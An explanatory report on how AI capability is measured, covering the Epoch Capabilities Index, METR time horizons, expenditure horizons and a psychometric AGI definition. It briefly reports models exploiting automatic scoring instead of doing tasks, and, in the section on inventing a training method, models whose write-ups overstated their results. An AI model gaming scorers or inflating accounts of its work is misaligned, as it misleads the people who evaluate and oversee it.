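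Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch AI reported that week that it had scored 174, the latest record. In October, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the expected range. Epoch AI noted that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but called the score "just one data point".

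Models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for particular fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Astra, with an initial general score of 166, scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but led on software with 167. Other combined scores can rank the same models differently. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis's index.

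In November, Epoch AI changed how it fits the equation. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified margins of error. It produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, so two models can be compared directly by calculating the probability that one is more capable than the other. For example, Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average.

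*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identified a weakness in the new version within days. The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score implies infinite capability. Perfect scores therefore have to be clipped to a slightly lower number, and the choice of number changes the capability estimate. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, clipping to 99% puts a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 33 points above. A model's other results reduce the effect, but it falls on the best models because they are the ones that get perfect scores.

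The data are also sparsest at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most results on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the index overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. METR also has trouble at the top of the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

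### The acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI's main finding from the index is that progress sped up in 2024. Its September 2026 analysis fits one straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that don't reason at length before answering, and another to the reasoning models since OpenAI's o1-mini. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The second line also starts about 5 points above the first in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

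An earlier analysis by Ho and colleagues looked for a single change in the rate of progress, without separating the two kinds of model. It found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration and notes that METR's time horizons show a similar but smaller acceleration later that year.

On its own, the bend is weak evidence. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which they knew the true pace of progress. When the pace doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the pace was perfectly steady, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% with some settings. The date also fits the usual explanation slightly poorly, because April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. But the date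 of a fitted bend can easily be a few months off, especially when the real change was a jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test. It uses four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. This is fairer than choosing the curve that fits best in hindsight, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

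On the first three measures, progress had sped up, and the best predictor was two separate lines, one for non-reasoning models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

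Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values that fill in the gaps between releases, and with only the main numbered models. The conclusions did not change. However, Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on other tasks may not have accelerated.

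The business-school cases from Patel and colleagues fit that warning. When their partial-credit scores are converted with the logistic curve, OpenAI's models gained 0.86 units in roughly the year from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model, and 0.49 in the eleven months from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. These gains show no acceleration on work outside mathematics and code, but they come from one benchmark and one company, and flaws in the checklists could lower the later scores.

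### Why one number can summarize many tests

A combined score is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do better than average on others. In people, scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to do well on shape puzzles and arithmetic. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and the common element behind it the general factor, or g. IQ is an estimate of g.

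Language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as people do, and the pattern is stronger in models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed 591 models and found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in their test scores, compared with a typical 40% to 50% in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between every pair of six well-known benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. For the 19 models with complete results on five of these benchmarks, a single factor was enough to summarize the scores by the usual statistical criterion.

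The general factor in models is probably due in good part to how widely the models vary, so the 66% is not a sign that models have more general intelligence than people. Models differ from one another far more than adults do. The largest in such a study may have hundreds of times as many weights as the smallest, and newer models are better trained in almost everything. Similarly, if a school gave the same tests to pupils aged five to eighteen, reading, arithmetic and geography scores would correlate very strongly, mostly because the older pupils know more of everything. The correlations would be much weaker among eighteen-year-olds alone.

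Ilić and Gignac were cautious for a different reason. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because that would require good performance on spatial tests as well as verbal ones, and the models had taken only fairly similar text-based tests.

The general factor justifies ranking models by one score, at least when they are far apart. Fable 5.2 will beat GPT-4 at nearly any benchmark task. For models a few points apart, such as Astra and Fable 5.1, the ranking depends on the task. The correlations between tests also can't show whether equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

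### Whether equal steps on the index are equal gains

Epoch AI says that a 10-point jump on the index should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index, and that changes in the slope of the trend show progress speeding up or slowing down.

Critics object that the logistic curve produces these equal steps by assumption. It isn't the only S-shaped curve that test theorists use. The main alternative derives from the bell curve, and the two are so similar that data from benchmarks can rarely distinguish them. But they can disagree about which of two gains is larger. Take a model that improves from 50% to 88% on a benchmark, and a successor that improves from 88% to 99%:

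| Curve | Gain from 50% to 88% | Gain from 88% to 99% | Second gain relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | 31% larger |
| Bell curve | 1.17 | 1.15 | 2% smaller |

Progress sped up with the logistic curve and stayed at about the same pace with the other. The equation also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope, but guessing and faulty questions give real benchmarks curves of different shapes. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the data determine only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them.

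IQ has the same problem. Test makers set the average score at 100 and spread the other scores to follow a bell curve. This scaling makes the gap between 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145, but nobody has measured whether the two gaps represent the same difference in intelligence.

The choice of curve affects the overall pattern less than this suggests. Many benchmarks of different difficulties overlap, so most models have some results near the middle of a curve, where the alternative curves are nearly the same. Replacing the models' scores with their ranks also barely changes the pattern, since scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97. But ranks contain no information about the size of any gain, so a chart that looks the same with ranks is poor evidence that the index has measured the sizes correctly.

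Epoch AI's claim holds in a narrower form. If the logistic curve fits, a 10-point gain anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML. This gives the gain a definite and useful meaning, but only in terms of success on benchmarks. No choice of curve can settle whether eight times the odds on a puzzle test always represents the same amount of extra ability.

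A more serious objection is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers write tests that can separate current models from those they expect soon, since a test that every model fails or passes is of no use. Most of the many new benchmarks that appeared around 2024 tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models excel. If the mix of tests shifts toward the strengths of new models, their scores on the index rise faster even if their general ability does not. The apparent acceleration might then be partly an artefact.

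The slopes give this some support. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the calculation's penalty on large values. In principle the equation corrects for steepness, but the penalty lowers the estimated slopes, so the correction may be too small. Suppose scores on a new benchmark rise from 27% to 73%. If its true slope is 2, capability rose by 1 unit, but with an estimated slope of 1.5, the calculated rise is 1.33. An error like this across many new benchmarks would look like an acceleration.

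A change in slope between older and newer tests would also explain why WeirdML was the only one of the four measures Epoch AI tested that showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it has no boundary between old and new tests. The mathematics index combines one older, shallower benchmark with several newer, steeper ones. METR's time horizon combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, which may be steeper. The three measures that sped up could therefore share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

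Epoch AI's checks don't fully answer the objection about the timing of tests. Filling in the gaps between releases addresses only the timing of models. The mathematics index answers the objection better because it gives every question its own difficulty and slope, but its questions still come from the same mixture of old and new benchmarks.

The evidence for the jump in late 2024 is stronger than the evidence for the steeper trend after it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 143. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the extra reasoning, came out two months later and scored 138. The two models took much the same tests, so changes in the tests over the years can't explain the gap. The gap could still reflect a pool of tests that favors mathematics and code, but the improvement in those subjects was real. The claim that yearly progress has been more than twice as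 fast since then is harder to defend because it compares score gaps between 2023 models on one set of tests with score gaps between 2026 models on a largely different set.

One could test the objection by running a few dozen models from 2023 to 2026 on the same set of tasks. The set would need a wide range of difficulties in every subject, including subjects where computers can't check the answers. If the bend still appeared, the tests probably didn't cause it.

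The index also has the usual faults of benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models train for particular tests more aggressively than other developers, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs many evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would make the same questions count about twice as much. A high score also does not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the index's two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

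### A scale without a human score

The formula for the number of generations left needs a human score on the same scale as the models' scores, but Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that the ECI has no human baseline and that no ECI value corresponds to AGI. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's, but its distance from a human score is therefore unknown.

To get an ECI score, people would have to take the same benchmarks as models under the same conditions, which would be expensive but possible. People's different strengths are a larger problem, because the single scale works only when test-takers resemble one another, as models do. Suppose a person scores 90% on a visual puzzle test with a difficulty of 150 and 10% on a science exam with a difficulty of 140, both with slopes of 0.2. Their score would be 161 based on the puzzle test and 129 based on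 the exam. This 32-point difference is more than two years of recent AI progress. An average of the two would mostly reflect how many tests of each kind the person took.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an unofficial version of the index, tries to avoid this by giving each model four scores instead of one. It also adds results from humans at several skill levels. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, although according to the post this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. In the summer of 2026, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps. They had probably passed the average person, but not human experts, on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If the trend stays linear, they will pass the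 top groups in 2027 and 2028.

Those dates are fragile. In four of ten runs, the calculation settled on a different solution that placed the human groups slightly differently, which moved the dates by a few months to several years.

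## Measuring models by the time and money people need for the same task

The nonprofit METR measures models by how long tasks take people, a human comparison that the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates the task length at which the model fails half the time. That length, in minutes or hours of human work, is the model's time horizon.

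### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from single steps that take people a second to projects that take them about 30 hours.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
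| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for 30 times the speed |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Time people. Several professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long.
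2. Run the model. It attempts each task six times with suitable tools, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is where the curve crosses 80%.

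The curve is the logistic one from item response theory, with human time standing in for difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's strength, and β is how much its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

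| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in real models. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

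A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

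Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, although the name also leads people to think so. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as one long task either, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

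### How fast the horizon has grown

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR published them:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Yearly growth on the revised tasks |
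|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.

Changing the tasks greatly affected the measured gain between generations. On the original set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, about 26 times as long. On the revised set, the horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 61. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the revised set better, but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

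The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

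The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons because most of these errors affect all models alike. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the ratios between models would stay the same. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

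### Whether the tasks can still measure the best models

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 revised tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

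The method of calculation also matters more near the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The correction probably explains why Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes in January to 293 later.

A model's horizon can even fall when the model does better. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve, mistakes on trivial tasks can add hours to the horizon.

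METR's update of November 20, 2026 (Kinniment et al.) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which raised the upper limit of what it could measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. In that report, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

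Those figures are plausible but rough. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. If Astra's horizon is a working week, it reached the upper end of that range months early. But Cotra was forecasting results on the older tasks, and switching to a new set can change a horizon considerably, as it did for GPT-5.

### One version step larger than all earlier progress

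Although time has equal intervals, each extra hour of horizon does not necessarily represent the same amount of progress. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this one version added more than all earlier AI research, from the first computers to reasoning models.

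Measurement error doesn't explain this, although the confidence intervals are wide and, at 80% success, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Any step that more than doubles the time horizon exceeds all earlier progress, and such steps recur on an exponential trend. The step from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was another example.

The proposed fix is to take logarithms and count doublings instead of minutes. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5. GPT-2, at about two seconds, is 13.1 doublings below Opus 4.5, so the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a tenth of the gain from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. That is still a large gain for two and a half months, but it is believable.

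The argument for logarithms is that the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty:

human time = c × 2^(difficulty − ability)

The constant c sets the unit of time. Each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time, and each extra unit of ability halves it. An adult who remembers 7 × 8 answers in a second, while a child who has to add up sevens may take half a minute. A doctoral student in mathematics might need an hour to solve an exam problem that would take the same adult weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as good at mathematics. If the formula is right, a model's ability rises with the logarithm of its horizon.

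Some evidence supports this. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions usually find that the times spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, and they model a person's ability as a factor that multiplies the time. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of the horizon also rises almost linearly with the share of tasks solved, and the horizon doubles for about every 6 percentage points. The exponential growth in horizons and the fairly steady rise in test scores therefore reflect the same progress.

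Toby Ord's account of why models fail on long tasks leads to a similar scale. It treats a task as a chain of steps, with the same small chance of a fatal error at each one. A model with a 2% chance of error per step gets through about 34 steps half the time, and one with a 1% chance gets through about 69. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, and halving it at regular intervals makes the horizon grow exponentially. The account fits only approximately, because it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while the measured one is about a fifth as long.

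However, equal steps in the logarithm of human time are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether difficulty rises evenly on this scale by fitting a flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly evenly over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The curve was also better than METR's method at predicting results left out of the fitting.

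The rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 may partly reflect the easy stretch between GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of about 60, which models could cross without much gain in ability. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, about a year later, the horizon rose another twelvefold, doubling every three and a half months. The easy stretch can't explain that later growth, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less certain than the earlier ones.

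A defender of plain hours can reply that time is what matters in practice. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can take over a two-day job may be worth twice as much as one that can take over a one-day job. On this view, our sense that a mathematician isn't hundreds of times better than a layperson is mistaken, because we compress large differences in ability just as our ears compress large differences in loudness.

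The time and money people need for the same task are a reasonable measure of a model's usefulness, but they make it harder to say where "human level" is. A model could do an average physicist's work in a hundredth of the hours and still be unable to do what the best physicists do. Most physicists of 1915 could not have discovered general relativity, however many hours they had.

The number of steps left to a goal depends heavily on whether steps are measured in minutes or in doublings. If the goal is 40 hours, one working week, Opus 4.6 is four steps the size of the last one away when steps are equal in minutes, but only 1.3 steps away when they are equal in doublings. Doublings are better for comparing generations because they track test scores more closely and don't make every new model outweigh all the earlier ones.

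### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

The skilled workers METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and spend much of their time learning what a regular employee already knows.

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small set of real jobs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes, and one that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor between 40 and 144 hours. Astra's horizon of one working week would only just reach the low end of that range.

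The people who were timed also failed often. In the largest group of tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Fitting the same curve to people's results as to a model's gives people a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. GPT-5 passed that in 2025, so by this definition models are already well above human level on METR's tasks. This definition is weak because METR asked people to work as fast as possible, and some may have given up on tasks they could have finished. "An eight-hour task" means that the people who finished it took about eight hours, and many others may not have finished.

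The tasks are tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and needs little background, and a program can check the answer for nearly all of them. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, none of the models in the 2025 study exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half. But success rates rose about as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones, which suggests that messiness lowers models' success rates without stopping their progress.

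Automatic scoring has a similar effect. METR found that success rates drop substantially when a person judges whether the work is good enough. A colleague might still reject code that passes every test. The new open-ended tasks in the November update gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

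Horizons also depend on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks and found that in some fields models could handle only tasks that take people seconds or minutes. Horizons seemed to grow exponentially in other fields too, but METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so horizons for software can't be assumed to apply to accounting or nursing.

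The time a model saves depends on how long people spend checking its work and redoing what it gets wrong. Suppose an office gives a model a suitable eight-hour task at which it succeeds half the time, and a person needs one hour to check the result and eight to redo the task after a failure. The expected human time is 1 + 0.5 × 8, or five hours, which saves three. If checking takes four hours, the expected time is eight hours and nothing is saved. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* similarly argues that a 50% success rate can transform research where someone checks everything, but would be disastrous where the output goes straight to a customer. It puts the success rate needed there somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

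### The expenditure horizon

Time horizons ignore the cost of the model's work and count each attempt only as a success or a failure. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that addresses both problems, the expenditure horizon, for tasks where one can keep improving a result. It is the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

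Plotting the improvement against the money spent, for people and for the agent, shows where the two curves cross. Agents usually make faster progress at first and then stop finding improvements. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks the apples there cheaply, but running it again doesn't help because those apples are gone.

METR tried this approach on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. The problem is tiny compared with training a commercial model, but it resembles that work. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, is now widely used. Two frequent contributors told METR that speeding up the training by another 1% takes roughly 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

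METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents, which started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in training times and vanished when METR tested the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

At $2,500 per 1% speedup, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a 1.2% speedup, or about one second. People would need 20 hours to match it. METR concludes that agents working alone do not dramatically speed up progress on this problem.

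The horizon also overstates how much money an agent saves. Suppose an agent gains 0.8% for its first $500 but needs $3,000 to reach 1.2%, and people would also charge $3,000 for 1.2%. The agent's expenditure horizon is then $3,000, but running it that far saves nothing. It is more sensible to stop it at $500, which saves $1,500 because people would charge $2,000 for the same 0.8%.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human work, which METR based on two interviews and a language model's rough estimates. If 1% really costs $5,000, an agent that can't get past 1.2% has a horizon of $6,000. A different price would probably not change the ranking of the agents. The results also may not carry over to other problems, since nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained their models on NanoGPT.

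This measure has one advantage over the time horizon for identifying human-level performance, because the comparison has an endpoint. If an agent remained better value than people at every budget, the curves would never cross again and there would be no expenditure horizon. The agent would then have overtaken people on that problem in both quality and cost.

It leaves out people who work with AI, who may do better than people or AI alone. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 for the same research task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

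### Inventing a training method

Improving a program by 1% is different from having a new idea. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch AI scored them by the share of the human method's gain that they achieved:

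share = improvement from the model's method / improvement from the human method

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, so anyone relying on the write-ups would have overestimated the progress.

The human mark of 100% on this scale is high because Epoch AI picked a human method after it had succeeded, and the ideas that other researchers tried and abandoned don't lower the human score. A typical researcher with the same budget might have scored far below 100%. The test also covers only one invention, so the gap between 15% and 2% is weak evidence of which model is better at research in general.

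Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their higher scores don't show how much better they had become at inventing one. To measure that gain, Epoch AI would need to test both the older and newer models on a problem for which people developed a method after the newer models' training data ended.

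## Comparing a model's range of abilities with a person's

A model could handle programming tasks that take a professional a week and still be unable to remember a conversation from the day before. Its time horizon and combined benchmark score wouldn't show this gap, because each is a single number. An ability profile instead has separate scores for memory, reasoning, vision and other abilities, each compared with people's scores.

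### The standard map of human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a psychological classification of human abilities, named after the three researchers whose work it combines. It is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together from one person to the next. People who are good at repeating back a string of digits tend to be good at repeating letters too, so the two tests probably draw on the same ability.

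The theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. These are grouped into broad abilities in the middle level, and the top level is the general factor that IQ estimates. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a summary by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, including fluid reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and visual processing, as well as smell and touch. By the 2000s, nearly all major IQ tests that a psychologist gives in person followed the theory at least implicitly.

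### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-wrote, turns this map into a 100-point score for AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement and groups the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

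| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
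| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

At least 12 of the 30 points gained came from handling images and sound: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing and 2 in working memory. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not process either. Part of this gain cannot happen again, because a developer can add audio processing to a model only once.

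The scoring is coarse, because each domain consists of narrow abilities worth a few points each and an evaluator decides by hand how many a model has earned. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different evaluators to give somewhat different scores. They also acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, though the weights may matter less than one would expect. Without vision, hearing and speed, for example, GPT-4 would score 34% and GPT-5 63%, a gain of 29 points instead of 30.

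The human end of the scale is less precise than the definition suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, so many people with a university degree would fall short of it. Burnell and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed a comparison group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, object that earlier frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for naming its comparison group, but criticizes it for not specifying whether a model may wait for a person's prompt or has to act on its own.

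In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this scale provides no measure of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines the 43 points GPT-5 is missing. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) Many of them involve vision. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than guessing.

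Some low scores on visual reasoning tests came partly from models' trouble reading the images, so these scores can understate how well the models reason. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test, people look at a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. Leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people.

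Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from its users. Developers work around this by putting earlier material back into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

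Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could pass that threshold and still have a serious weakness. For example, a model with full marks in nine domains and 6 out of 10 for memory storage would score 96%.

### How the averaging rule changes the answer

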